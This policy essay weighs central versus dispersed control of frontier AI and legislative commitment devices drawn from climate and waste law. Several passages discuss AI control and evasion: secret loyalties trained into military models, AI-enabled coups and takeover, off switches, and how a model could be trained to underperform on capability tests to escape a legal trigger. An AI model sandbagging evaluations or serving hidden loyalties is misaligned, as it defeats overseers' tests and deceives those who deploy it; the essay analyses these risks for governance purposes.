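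Legislators could save time by passing a short law and leaving the technical details to experts. Enow suggests letting standing expert bodies decide within limits that elected representatives set, with audits and review. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a plan that Kornbluh attributes to Senator Mark Kelly, would have science, defence and health agencies sort AI into hazard levels and publish the safeguards for each within six months. The European standards bodies had a narrower job, and after 41 months they had finished one standard.

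## Should advanced AI be placed under a single authority?

A determined developer can avoid one country's strict laws by moving to another, so some researchers want to put the most advanced AI under one authority, which could be a government, a group of governments or a body set up by treaty. Like the eco-authoritarians, they would give up some freedom for the sake of survival. The case for central control is stronger for AI than for emissions, because only a few companies make frontier AI and a single bad release might cause a catastrophe.

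### The urn of inventions

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019) makes the most general version of this argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). Nobody has yet drawn a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom attributes this to luck. Nuclear bombs turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. If they had needed only a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass, a student could have destroyed a city.

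Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people (about 1.2 billion today) or a fall of more than half in global GDP that lasts over a decade. In the semi-anarchic condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from doing things that nearly everyone condemns, nothing can reliably make states cooperate when their security is at stake, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too.

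He describes four types of vulnerability:

- Type 1: destruction becomes so easy that a few malicious people are enough. A freely available AI model that could guide an amateur through making a deadly pathogen might be an example.
- Type 2a: a few powerful actors are able to cause devastation and have a reason to risk it. One of Bostrom's examples is a race to superintelligence, in which the leading developer must either launch an unsafe system or lose its lead to someone more reckless.
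- Type 2b: a great many people each do a little harm, and the total is devastating. He imagines a climate so sensitive that emissions cause 15 or 20°C of warming.
- Type 0: a technology has a hidden danger, and even people who cooperate well go ahead with it because they have misjudged the risk.

Bostrom considers several remedies and finds most too weak. Stopping all invention would itself be a catastrophe, and punishment doesn't deter people who are willing to die. If one person in a million would use an easily made weapon that could destroy a city, there would be more than 8,000 such people worldwide, and the police would have to catch nearly all of them beforehand. He imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI watches the recordings, and officers step in when it flags something suspicious. At $140 per person a year, this would cost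 less than 1% of world GDP.

In Type 2a, the states themselves are the danger, so watching citizens does little good, and Bostrom turns to global governance that could make states keep an agreement. Type 2b also needs global governance, but much less policing. Emissions take decades to build up, governments can punish polluters afterwards, and it doesn't matter much if a few get away with it. Even a far worse climate problem would therefore give no reason to make anyone wear a surveillance camera.

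Bostrom argues that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the vulnerable world hypothesis is false, but he doesn't claim that it is true. He also doesn't claim that surveillance and world government would be good overall. He warns that a harmful ideology might end political progress for good if it captured a world government, and that building a surveillance system for emergencies risks "turnkey totalitarianism". But he says that one superpower able to impose safety on everyone else would in theory be enough to stabilise the world. His argument therefore supports an authority strong enough to prevent catastrophe, whether or not anyone could remove it.

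He thinks it may be too late to build such an authority once the danger is obvious. Timing matters for AI because frontier models still need thousands of specialised chips, so for now inspectors can watch data centres and leave everyone else alone. If people could one day train a dangerous model on a home computer, only constant surveillance of everyone, something like the Panopticon, could reliably stop them.

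### Three proposals for central control

The first proposal is a national project. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) argues for one on security grounds, warning that Chinese spies have almost certainly penetrated all the leading American AI companies. It cites a recommendation from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission for a new "Manhattan Project", named after the programme that built the atomic bomb. A government could enforce its monopoly by taking over the companies' computers and banning large training runs anywhere else in the country, but it would have no such power abroad.

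Some people want public ownership for other reasons. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) proposes turning the two companies into national laboratories under democratic control if investors abandon them. Bernie Sanders has proposed taking a public stake in AI companies through a tax paid in shares. Fortune (2026) reports that Alex Karp, head of the software company Palantir, warned his peers in June that supporters of nationalisation had the momentum. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) objects that people have called for central control of every major new technology. That history is a reason to be suspicious of such calls, though AI could still be the exception.

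The second proposal is an international project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined here as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. The philosopher William MacAskill outlines one in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), published by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to very advanced AI. His model is Intelsat, the intergovernmental organisation that ran early communications satellites. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would ban frontier training outside the project and hire one or more companies to build AGI, and eventually superintelligence, for them.

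The United States would hold 52% of the shares, enough to win ordinary votes alone. Major decisions, such as what goals to give the AI, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. The United States could therefore block a major decision, as could any four of the other eight founders. Countries outside the project that agreed to stop frontier training would get cheap access to the AI, a share of the profits and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that refused would lose all AI-related trade with members.

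Intelsat is an imperfect precedent for placing advanced AI under a single authority. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* describes how Intelsat faced competition from domestic satellite systems in the 1970s, regional ones in the 1980s and fibre-optic cables in the 1990s, before its privatisation in 2001. Telephone customers had no reason to object to this competition, but an AI project that depended on its monopoly to go slowly and safely would have failed long before 2001.

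The third proposal is a treaty under which nobody builds superintelligence for now. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft of such a treaty, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks from AI. A council led by the United States and China would run it. The treaty would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the chips in a monitored facility. People could go on using existing models.

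The treaty would also ban some research, because better methods let developers do more with the same chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a run of 10²² operations, which needs no approval, could in a little over four years match what a run at the banned level produces today. They expect inspectors to rely partly on interviews and whistleblowers, since only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the research. Countries that broke the rules would first face sanctions. Members could then use "other means at their disposal", which seems to leave room for sabotage or force.

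*Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes a milder version, with an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. Chips would report to both their owners and the agency how much computing they did. The agency and its member countries would agree on computing limits, which would have the force of law in those countries. The agency could lower the limits as methods improved.

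Scher and colleagues admitted in 2025 that governments had no will to sign their treaty. Interest in limiting AI has grown since. In September 2026, *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) urged governments to ban superintelligence without waiting for another warning. The same week, twenty countries and the European Union asked the UN for a watchdog to verify compliance with AI rules, according to *Twenty nations ask the UN to referee the AI frontier* (Linford, 2026). The United States and China, home to most frontier AI companies, were not among them.

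AI companies have started asking for limits too. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that two of OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, want AI labs to agree on how capable superintelligence may become, with safeguards in place before each increase in capability. But companies can't force a rival to join such an agreement.

### Why one project might be worse than several

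In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson tentatively conclude that merging Western AGI development into a single project would do more harm than good. They stress that they are very unsure, and that nobody should be confident of the opposite either.

Critics of a single authority worry mainly about the concentration of power. Rival developers have the expertise to notice when one of them is hiding something, and a commercial reason to say so. Competition also pushes companies to sell their best systems, so the rest of the world can use them. A single project could copy these benefits by rule, for instance by letting many firms sell access to its models. But the government could repeal that rule without threatening the project's survival, whereas a company that gets worse at serving its customers loses them to a rival.

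A single project should reduce racing between Western companies, though Hadshar and Davidson think regulation could also achieve much of that reduction. But a single project might make the race with China worse by prompting China to merge its own projects and try harder to steal Western work.

The effect on security is also unclear. Suppose five projects each have a 10% chance of losing a dangerous model to thieves. If the thefts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 41%. A single project that was equally hard to steal from would reduce this to 10%. But it would also be a much more valuable target, and if thieves tried hard enough to raise its risk to 41%, the benefit would disappear.

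MacAskill, also writing for Forethought, is more favourable to centralisation as long as several democracies share control. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that if the first AGI project might become something like a world government, a coalition of democracies should lead it, and it should have a time limit. MacAskill shares some of Hadshar and Davidson's fears and lists concentrated power among his main hesitations. He bases the American share of the votes on what he thinks Washington would accept, and he doesn't claim that the arrangement is fair to the rest of the world.

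### How AI could help a small group seize power

Coups usually need a lot of people. In August 1991, hardliners in Moscow tried to take over the Soviet government, but an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament and the coup collapsed within days. If AI systems did the work of soldiers and officials, fewer people would be in a position to refuse.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) identifies three dangers. Leaders could replace staff with AI systems loyal only to them. Someone could train hidden loyalties into a system, and an army that bought it would not know whom the system really served. A few people could keep the most powerful systems to themselves and use them to plan a coup or hack their opponents' weapons.

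A single project could make all three dangers worse. Suppose its director tells an engineer to make a military model secretly loyal to the president. If several companies were competing, the engineer could take a job elsewhere, and experts at a rival firm might find the hidden loyalty while testing a product. In a secret national project, the engineer might have nowhere else to work, and telling a journalist could be a crime.

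The report focuses on coups within a single country. In a shorter version for the online forum LessWrong, Davidson and colleagues add that the best way to take over the world might be to start with a coup in whichever country leads in AI. They say this closely resembles a takeover by AI itself, except that the AI seizes power for a small group. A project could therefore solve the technical problem of controlling its AI and still be dangerous, because an AI that reliably obeys its controllers will also obey bad ones.

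### Torges's 23%

In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, Torges (2026) estimates a chance of about 23% that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future, meaning that they could choose the long-run direction of civilisation and nobody could remove them. The estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that researchers solve the *alignment problem*, so that AI reliably does what its controllers intend.

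Torges lists routes by which an autocrat, an elected leader, a company head or some combination of them might take over. He gives each route a probability range, based on his gut feeling and a simple model whose inputs are also gut feelings, then adds the midpoints. For example, he gives 2–10% to the leader of an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI, which adds about 6 points to the total. This is one of his two largest routes, along with an alliance between a democratic head of government and a leading AI company.

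Nearly all the routes also depend on his guess of about 70% that one country could gain a decisive advantage over the rest of the world. Halving that guess would cut the total from 23% to about 12%. The 23% assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that alignment is solved. Someone who gives superintelligence a 50% chance of arriving by then, and alignment a 50% chance of being solved if it does, would lower the 23% to about 6%. That figure excludes the danger from AI that nobody controls.

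The 23% therefore reflects how worried one careful person is, and there is no record of similar events to test it against. Torges doesn't compare a world with one AI project to a world with several, so the figure doesn't measure the danger of centralisation. His ranking of the routes is more useful because it depends less on the exact numbers. By his estimate, more than half of the risk involves a head of government, so handing frontier AI to a president on safety grounds could strengthen one of the people he worries about most.

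### Companies can concentrate power too

Leaving AI to private companies doesn't guarantee that power stays dispersed. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, argues that governments will increasingly need AI to protect themselves from other people's AI. Developers already need it to fix software flaws that AI can find, and armies may eventually depend on it completely. The leading companies are within a few months of each other, but if AI dramatically sped up its own development, one of them could pull far ahead while governments still relied on its products.

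Scher and colleagues estimate that if a company built the first superintelligence under present conditions, perhaps one to ten people would control it. They use this estimate to answer the objection that their treaty would help authoritarians. They accept that governments could abuse chip tracking and the monitoring of researchers, but consider this risk smaller than that of letting the AI race continue.

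Torges attributes only about 8 of his 23 percentage points of risk to routes through a company leader, mainly because a company would have to get past its own government. To stop the company, that government would need to see what it was doing. The White House accord of September 2026 doesn't help much with this, because it leaves audits to the companies' boards and names no public authority to receive the reports or impose penalties (Görgen 2026, *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*). Nationalising the company would let the government see much more, but it would also remove the separation between company and state that makes Torges less worried about companies.

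### Keeping AI in many hands

The most modest alternative is several developers under public supervision. *Open global investment as a governance model for AGI*, a 2025 paper by Bostrom, describes one or more AI companies that sell shares to investors worldwide and follow rules set by a government. Bostrom tentatively finds this model relatively attractive and suggests resisting nationalisation. People often cite his earlier paper in support of global control, but he now leans towards something much closer to the present arrangement. Shareholders abroad would receive some of the profits but have little power to stop a dangerous model.

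In *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio (2023) proposes an international network of public-interest laboratories that would study safe AI and build AI to defend against dangerous systems. With several laboratories in different countries, theft from one laboratory, or political capture of it, would not compromise the whole network. But if the laboratories shared their best models, a thief could steal those models by breaking into the least secure laboratory.

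Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wants to speed up technologies that help defenders more than attackers. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he recommends things like better air filtration, faster vaccines and more secure software. Bostrom supports the same general idea, which he calls differential technological development, but thinks it can't deal with weapons that stay easier to use than to stop.

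Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), doubt that AI will transform society as suddenly as Bostrom's race to superintelligence implies. They want governments to make society more resilient and to avoid concentrating AI in a few hands, because they think concentration would create single points of failure. An AI model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether the email is for marketing or phishing, so they would rather put the defences in email filters and browsers. They also want several regulators instead of one, as Ostrom might have.

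The strongest objection to this is that wide access gives catastrophic abilities to the people most likely to misuse them. Scher and colleagues argue that some weapons, possibly including biological ones, will be cheap to use and almost impossible to defend against. Even where defenders eventually win, they may be too slow at first. For example, AI might find flaws in hospital software months before the hospitals could fix them all.

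The danger depends on the kind of attack. A software company can send a repair to millions of computers in a day, so giving defenders early access to a powerful model could help a lot. A new biological virus, however, could spread around the world before anyone had tested a vaccine. Making one requires DNA and equipment as well as instructions, and Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA for everyone else. This would block one route to disaster without giving anyone control of AI, though it wouldn't help against a superintelligence that its makers couldn't correct.

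In *On Democratizing ASI to Preserve Civil Liberties* (Dickens, 2026), the blogger Michael Dickens tries to work out how personal AI for everyone might keep power balanced. He suggests improving AI in small steps and giving each new version to everybody before building the next. Each step would have to be small enough that the new version could not defeat all the older ones combined. A developer who kept a version back would then risk a fight it could not win. Dickens gives the plan a 1–10% chance of overcoming the problem of developers keeping the best AI for themselves, and doubts that it would help with attackers.

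Dickens also notes that somebody would have to stop companies from taking bigger steps. Even this very dispersed future would therefore depend on central limits: a binding international agreement, monitoring of chips and perhaps a remote off switch for data centres.

### Limiting AI without owning it

A body that can stop a dangerous training run doesn't need to own the model. The IAEA can inspect a country's reactors without having an arsenal of its own. Proposals for a single authority often combine the power to limit AI with possession of it, but they can be separated:

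| Proposal | Who would have the strongest AI | Who could stop a dangerous training run |
|---|---|---|
| National project | One government | The same government |
| Forethought's Intelsat plan | A project run by nine founding countries | The founding countries |
| Scher and colleagues' treaty | The present owners of existing models; nobody could build stronger ones | A council led by the United States and China |
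| *Keep the Future Human* | Various developers, below a limit | National regulators and an international agency |
| Open global investment | One or more companies | The government that regulates them |

Most of the argument for control in Bostrom's paper supports limits on advanced AI rather than a single authority's possession of it. Ending a race requires competitors to know that everyone will stop, and keeping a dangerous model from spreading requires someone to prevent its release. Neither requires the enforcer to have a stronger model of its own. The best argument for possession is that a project with a monopoly could use advanced AI for medicine or defence while keeping rivals from racing it. This is a real advantage, but people would have to trust the project with power they were afraid to give anyone else.

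The power to limit AI can still turn into control of it. An agency that could switch off any data centre might use that power against every company except the one it favoured. To prevent this, Buterin proposed in a 2025 essay that large AI chips should stop working unless several international bodies signed a new permission each week, with a single permission covering every such chip in the world. The signatories could then slow everyone down together but couldn't favour one developer. Any exemption for armies or intelligence agencies would defeat the purpose, because the government that enforced the limit could keep advancing while everyone else was held back.

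Splitting authority can also help with models that already exist. In MacAskill's plan, the project would encrypt its model and divide it among the nine founders, six of whom would have to agree to unlock it. Every founder would also have access to off switches for the data centres, half of which would be in the United States. The off switches matter because the project has to unlock the model to use it, and American soldiers could seize the data centres while it was running. Such a system should be easy to stop and hard to restart. But a founder could stop it for selfish reasons, and eight allies who depend on the United States for their defence may not act very independently of it.

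Outside audits would make it harder to hide a forbidden training run or a secret loyalty in a model. Auditors would need to see the models a company uses only internally and report to somebody who could act. If they worked for the government that owned the project, it might keep their reports to itself. The reports could also go to a committee that included opposition legislators, as Ackerman proposed for other emergencies. But even honest auditors can't yet be sure of finding a loyalty that a skilled developer has tried to hide, which is a reason for an army to get its models from more than one developer.

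Mutual verification is the most promising safeguard between countries because it doesn't require them to trust each other. Under Scher and colleagues' treaty, the United States and China would use their own inspectors and intelligence agencies to check each other. Chips are expensive, come from a few factories and use a lot of electricity, so a large data centre would be hard to hide, but research is much easier to conceal. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that the choice of inspectors affects whether countries will accept a verification system and how likely it is to leak their secrets.

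Verification between governments doesn't protect people from those governments. One of Torges's routes is a deal between the leaders of the most powerful states, and a council led by the United States and China would bring those leaders together. Their legislatures and other countries would also need to see the inspection results and have some say when the council changed the rules.

They would especially need a say in when the limits ended. Scher and colleagues think their halt might last for decades, and one condition they suggest for lifting it is a globally monitored project to develop AI. A treaty could therefore give people much more time to decide who should control superintelligence, but they would eventually have to choose if they still wanted to build it.

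## Can elected governments commit themselves to act on time?

A legislature can respond quickly to a danger if it has made the hard decisions beforehand. It can decide by ordinary vote what counts as the danger, who must respond and by what date, so that it doesn't need to assemble a majority when the danger arises. Emergency powers are also fast, but they let the executive choose the response, whereas such a law fixes most of it in advance.

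Legislatures have tried several ways to commit themselves to act on time. They can set a binding target and appoint an independent adviser to check progress, or give an agency one narrow job. They can also write a default rule that takes effect if someone misses a deadline, or let courts and citizens enforce the law.

### Britain's carbon budgets

Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008 sets a binding emissions target. Only five Conservative MPs voted against the Act. Carbon Brief's *What the Climate Change Act does* (2025) says that David Cameron, then the Conservative leader, wanted independent experts to set the targets, but the Labour government kept that power for ministers.

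The Act first required an 80% cut in greenhouse gas emissions between 1990 and 2050, and a Conservative government raised this to net zero in 2019. Ministers must also set a *carbon budget*, a limit on emissions, for each five-year period about 12 years before it starts. The Climate Change Committee, a panel of experts, advises on each budget and reports on progress every year. Ministers must respond to its recommendations but can reject them. The UK Government's response to the 2025 report is more than 300 pages long.

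Britain met its first three carbon budgets, which covered 2008 to 2022. The Climate Change Committee's *Progress in reducing emissions* (2026) finds the country well on track to meet the fourth, which ends in 2027, and finds credible policies for the fifth, which ends in 2032. Emissions are now half their 1990 level. The Climate Change Act is only partly responsible, since the recession after 2008 and the pandemic made the early budgets easier to meet.

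Ministers also set those budgets when the 2050 goal was still an 80% cut. A harder test is the 68% cut by 2030 that Britain promised under the Paris Agreement. The committee estimates that the plans it considers credible or only somewhat risky would achieve 60%, and says the pace of cuts must almost double. Missing the 2030 target would not breach the Climate Change Act.

Courts have enforced the duty to have a plan and made ministers explain how it would work, but they couldn't make ministers more ambitious. In July 2022 the High Court ruled that the government's plan for the 2033–37 budget was unlawful because it gave too little detail on how ministers would meet the budget. Ministers published another plan in March 2023, which the court rejected in May 2024. A third followed in October 2025, four years after the first. According to the committee, it projects slower cuts from surface transport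 and buildings than the plan it replaced.

Conservative support for the Act has collapsed. On 24 June 2026 the House of Commons approved the seventh carbon budget, for 2038 to 2042, by 329 votes to 93. TheyWorkForYou's *Draft Carbon Budget Order 2026* (2026) shows that every Conservative and Reform UK member who voted opposed it. UK Parliament's *Carbon Budget Order 2026* (2026) records that the House of Lords had voted the day before, by 61 to 60, to regret the budget, though this did not block it.

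The current Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, has promised to repeal the Act. She says Labour's laws loaded Britain with costs and did nothing to cut global emissions (BBC, *Tories pledge to scrap landmark climate legislation*). Her party would first have to win a majority at the next election, which is due by August 2029, according to Ward of the London School of Economics. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, is "determined" to reach net zero by 2050 (Dennis, 2026, *Andy Burnham reaffirms commitment to 2050 net zero target*). But Wingate reported that ministers still had to decide on two North Sea oil and gas fields (2026, *Burnham affirms climate commitments*).

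A threat of repeal can weaken a law long before any vote, because a company considering a heat pump factory today has to guess what the law will require in 2032.

### Germany's court ruling and its aftermath

In Germany, judges made parliament set targets that it had left open. A 2019 law required emissions to fall 55% below their 1990 level by 2030 but did not adequately specify later cuts. People from Germany, Bangladesh and Nepal, some of them children, challenged it. In its *Order of the First Senate of 24 March 2021* (2021), the Federal Constitutional Court accepted the 2030 target but ruled that the law pushed too much of the burden past 2030, when people might have to give up a great deal of freedom to cut emissions in time. It described basic rights as "intertemporal guarantees of freedom", meaning that they protect people's freedom in the future as well as now. The court gave parliament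 until 31 December 2022 to fix the law.

Germany took only eight weeks to tighten its climate targets after the Federal Constitutional Court published its decision on 29 April 2021. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that the government adopted a draft two weeks after the decision. The Bundestag, the lower house, passed it on 24 June. International IDEA's *Neubauer et al. v Germany (Federal Constitutional Court, 2021)* lists the new targets as emissions cuts of 65% by 2030 and 88% by 2040, and climate neutrality by 2045 instead of 2050. An election was three months away, which probably helped, and adopting a target imposes no immediate costs.

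The law also contained a trigger, which did begin to impose burdens on people. Transport, buildings and other sectors each had an annual emissions limit. If a sector exceeded its limit, the responsible ministry had three months to propose an immediate programme of cuts. Transport and buildings repeatedly exceeded theirs. In April 2024 the transport minister warned that obeying the law might mean banning driving at weekends, and the Bundestag voted that month to abolish the trigger. The Sabin Center's *Greenpeace e.V. and Germanwatch e.V. v. Germany* explains that the new system uses projected emissions over several years and across all sectors together.

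Flachsland, Edenhofer and Zwar (2024) titled their paper on the change *Not a Disaster, but a Missed Opportunity*. The change makes some economic sense, because it lets the country cut emissions wherever that is cheapest. But no particular minister then has to act when car emissions don't fall.

Campaigners went back to court over the 2024 change, filing three constitutional complaints that had no hearing date by May 2026 (Wegener, 2026, *Recent Developments in German Environmental Policy and Law (2025–2026)*). In a separate case in January 2026, the Federal Administrative Court found that the government's 2023 climate programme fell at least 200 million tonnes of CO2 short of what the 2030 target required. It ordered the government to add measures but left the choice to ministers, who adopted a new programme in March with €8 billion in funding. Meanwhile, the governing parties were planning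 to drop a rule that new heating systems must run on at least 65% renewable energy.

Germany's emissions fell by only 0.1% in 2025 and are about 48% below their 1990 level, according to *Germany set to miss 2030 climate goals, independent body warns* (Hansen, 2026). The government's climate advisers, the Expertenrat für Klimafragen (2026), could not rule out Germany narrowly reaching a 65% cut in 2030, partly because its economy is weak, but they expected it to miss the 2040 target. Their May report, *Compliance with emissions budget by 2030 not confirmed* (2026), concludes that total emissions up to 2030 will exceed the legal limit.

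On 30 November 2026, claimants from the 2021 case filed another complaint, this time over three laws, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Klimaschützer klagen in Karlsruhe gegen schwarz-rote Politik* (2026). One of them, the environmental group BUND, objects to a law on storing captured CO2, which it thinks will prolong the use of fossil fuels.

Lindvall argued in 2021 that climate laws, advisory bodies and lawsuits were making democracies less short-sighted, but that democracies still weren't keeping their promises. Both points still seem right. A court can get parliament to adopt a better target in weeks, but replacing millions of boilers takes years and is noticeable to voters.

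### Agencies with one job

A legislature can also hand the later decisions to an agency. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell a medicine. In 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative that was already popular in Europe. Under the law at the time, a drug could go on sale after 60 days unless the FDA objected. The FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept objecting that the company hadn't shown thalidomide was safe, until doctors abroad discovered that the drug caused severe birth defects. Thalidomide harmed around 10,000 babies worldwide but very few in the United States. In 1962 Congress changed the law so that companies had to wait for the FDA's approval.

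Kelsey could hold out because she had a single question to answer and the power to refuse. But a narrow mandate can make an agency too cautious, because people blame its staff for the harm they allow and rarely for the benefits they delay. In 2012 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission approved the construction of new reactors for the first time since 1978. High costs and weak demand explain much of that gap, but the commission was also responsible for reactor safety and not for the pollution from coal plants that ran instead.

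Outsiders can hold such an agency to account most easily when they can measure its success. Since 1997, the Bank of England has set interest rates to meet an inflation target that the government chooses, currently 2%. When inflation reached 11.1% in October 2022, anyone could see how badly the Bank had missed its target. Outsiders would have no comparable number for judging an agency instructed to keep AI safe.

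### What happens when an agency misses a deadline

By the early 1980s, many members of Congress thought the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) was far too slow to regulate hazardous waste. In November 1984 President Ronald Reagan signed *The Hazardous and Solid Waste Amendments of 1984*, which required the EPA to decide how companies must treat each kind of waste before burying it. If the EPA failed to decide in time, a provision known as a "hammer" would automatically ban companies from putting that waste in the ground.

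The hammers gave chemical companies a reason to help the EPA finish its rules. Before, a company could use cheap landfills for as long as the EPA had no rule. With the hammers in place, it would be banned from using them if the EPA didn't finish in time.

Congress staggered the deadlines from 1986 to May 1990, starting with the most dangerous and widespread wastes. For example, one provision of the U.S. Code banned land disposal of certain listed wastes starting 32 months after Reagan signed the law, unless the EPA found the ban unnecessary. Some later deadlines carried a milder penalty at first, and the EPA missed some of those. But by the final deadline, when an outright ban would have begun, it had issued rules for all the wastes on the original schedule.

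The same law gave the EPA six months to write rules for any waste that it later added to the hazardous list, but no ban would follow if the agency was late. EPA's *Historical Information about the Hazardous Waste Land Disposal Restrictions (LDR) Program* acknowledges that the agency missed these deadlines. The Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, sued, and the EPA agreed to a timetable. It issued these rules in four stages between 1991 and 1998.

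This comparison is unusually good evidence that an automatic penalty speeds up rule-making, because the EPA was doing much the same work under the same law in both cases. It isn't a perfect experiment, since the agency was busy with the original wastes when the new ones came along.

The hammers also had drawbacks. Porter (1986), who ran the EPA's waste programme, counted 72 deadlines in the law, 58 of them within two and a half years. He expected the cost to industry to rise from $1–3 billion to $20 billion a year by the 1990s, and called the hammers typically "more draconian" than the agency's normal requirements. Congress also had to do much of the technical work itself. *The 1984 RCRA Amendments* observes that many passages of the law read more like an agency's regulations than legislation.

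The EU did the reverse with AI. When European standards bodies were late, it postponed the rules for high-risk systems, so the companies subject to those rules gained from the delay.

### Kornbluh's design for AI

Karen Kornbluh, a former American ambassador, borrowed from the waste law in a plan she published on 30 November 2026. She would have Congress write specific duties for AI companies into law instead of leaving an agency to derive them from vague wording. Companies would have to prove to independent testers that a model met safety standards, as drugmakers do with new drugs. An expert agency with its own funding would have firm deadlines, and default rules would take effect if it missed them. Citizens and state attorneys general could sue to enforce the law.

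Kornbluh wants automatic rules partly because the Supreme Court has let the president dismiss the heads of most independent agencies and has told judges to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of the law. A default rule would still take effect if the president appointed an agency head who preferred to do nothing.

Separate funding protects an agency less than she hopes. Her example, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, gets its money from the Federal Reserve so that Congress can't withhold it in the yearly budget. In 2025 Trump's appointees halted much of the bureau's work anyway, and Congress cut the amount the bureau could claim by nearly half.

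Her plan doesn't specify what the default rules would require, which may be the hardest part to write. Congress could ban the burial of untreated waste because companies could dispose of it in other ways, such as burning it. A default ban on all new AI models would stop harmless translation tools along with dangerous hacking tools.

### A law with a 30-day trigger

A more selective law would use a measured capability as its trigger. Suppose a legislature requires companies to let government-assigned testers examine their most capable models before release or wide internal use. The testers see whether each model can break into 20 well-defended practice networks without human help. If it gets into five or more, a set of duties applies automatically. For one such model, events might go like this:

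| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 March | The testers report that the model broke into five networks |
| 3 March | The regulator pauses the model's release |
| 24 March | Deadline for a court to uphold the pause or end it |
| 31 March | Deadline for the company to secure the model against theft, demonstrate a working off switch and file a safety plan |
| 1 June | The pause ends, unless the regulator convinces the court that the danger remains |

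The regulator's power to order pauses would itself end after three years unless the legislature renewed it. This rule applies the idea behind Ackerman's renewals without requiring an emergency.

The company's duties would begin with the test result, so a regulator that was idle or friendly to the company couldn't prevent them. Until the regulator published its security standards, the law would also need to limit the company to running the model on computers with no outside connection. The company would then want the standards published as soon as possible.

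Thirty days is short even by the pace of AI progress. If METR's time horizon doubles every four months, it grows by about 19% in 30 days. But the deadline only works for duties a company can carry out in a month, such as locking down a model, and not for inventing a reliable test for hidden loyalties. Congress gave the EPA up to 66 months for some wastes because the work was hard, and an AI law could stagger its deadlines in the same way.

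### How the trigger could fail

Measurement is the first difficulty, because luck affects any short test. A model that can break into 30% of all networks of this kind has a 24% chance of breaking into four or fewer in a test of 20, and so avoiding the trigger. A model that can break into only 20% has a 37% chance of setting it off. With 200 networks and a threshold of 50, both error rates fall to about 5%, but building that many realistic networks would be expensive. The test also wouldn't measure whether the model could help someone make a pathogen, so each danger would need its own test.

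Companies could try to beat the test. If a company could run the 20-network test five times on the stronger model and count only the most favourable result, the model's chance of escaping would rise from 24% to 74%. The law should therefore count every attempt. A company might also train a model to do badly on practice networks, or add hacking tools after the test. Chinese officials did much the same when they put air monitors where the air was clean. Surprise tests and retests after major changes would help but wouldn't catch everything.

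A captured regulator is harder to deal with. Court review protects a company from an unjustified pause, but no company will sue because the regulator failed to pause its model. Citizens might, which is a good reason to let them, as Kornbluh proposes. They would need to know the test results first, so the law would have to make the scores public, even if the details stayed secret.

The German trigger suggests that a trigger is most at risk the first time it has an unpopular result. An AI law might survive for years while no model reached the threshold, then lose majority support when it delayed a product that millions of people wanted. A legislature could lower this risk by starting with duties that cost little and keeping pauses brief. It could also apply the law to every large developer, so that companies that had already complied would want their rivals to comply too.

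### Binding later majorities

The objection that such laws are undemocratic because one majority makes decisions for the next is fairly weak in Britain. ECIU's *Debate on Carbon Budget 7* explains that the government may set a carbon budget above or below the committee's advice, and that both Houses of Parliament must approve it. A later Parliament can also repeal the whole Act by ordinary vote.

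The objection has more force in Germany, because the court relied on the constitution, which only a two-thirds majority in both chambers can change. But the judges left the new emissions limits to parliament. They held that it had to set the limits itself by passing laws, and couldn't merely approve limits the government had drawn up. In this respect, the ruling increased the power of elected members.

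Failing to act also binds later majorities. Voters in 2040 will be able to repeal a climate law, but they won't be able to undo the CO2 emissions of the 2020s or recall an AI model that a company published for download. However, this argument could be used to justify almost any restriction, since almost any might prevent some permanent harm, and a paused model might have helped people in the meantime. It is a better argument for a short pause that a court can end than for a permanent ban.

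A similar worry is that experts could end up making political decisions. Testers can establish that a model broke into five networks, but whether five is enough to delay a useful product is a political question. Elected members should vote on that number, perhaps with advice from a citizens' assembly.

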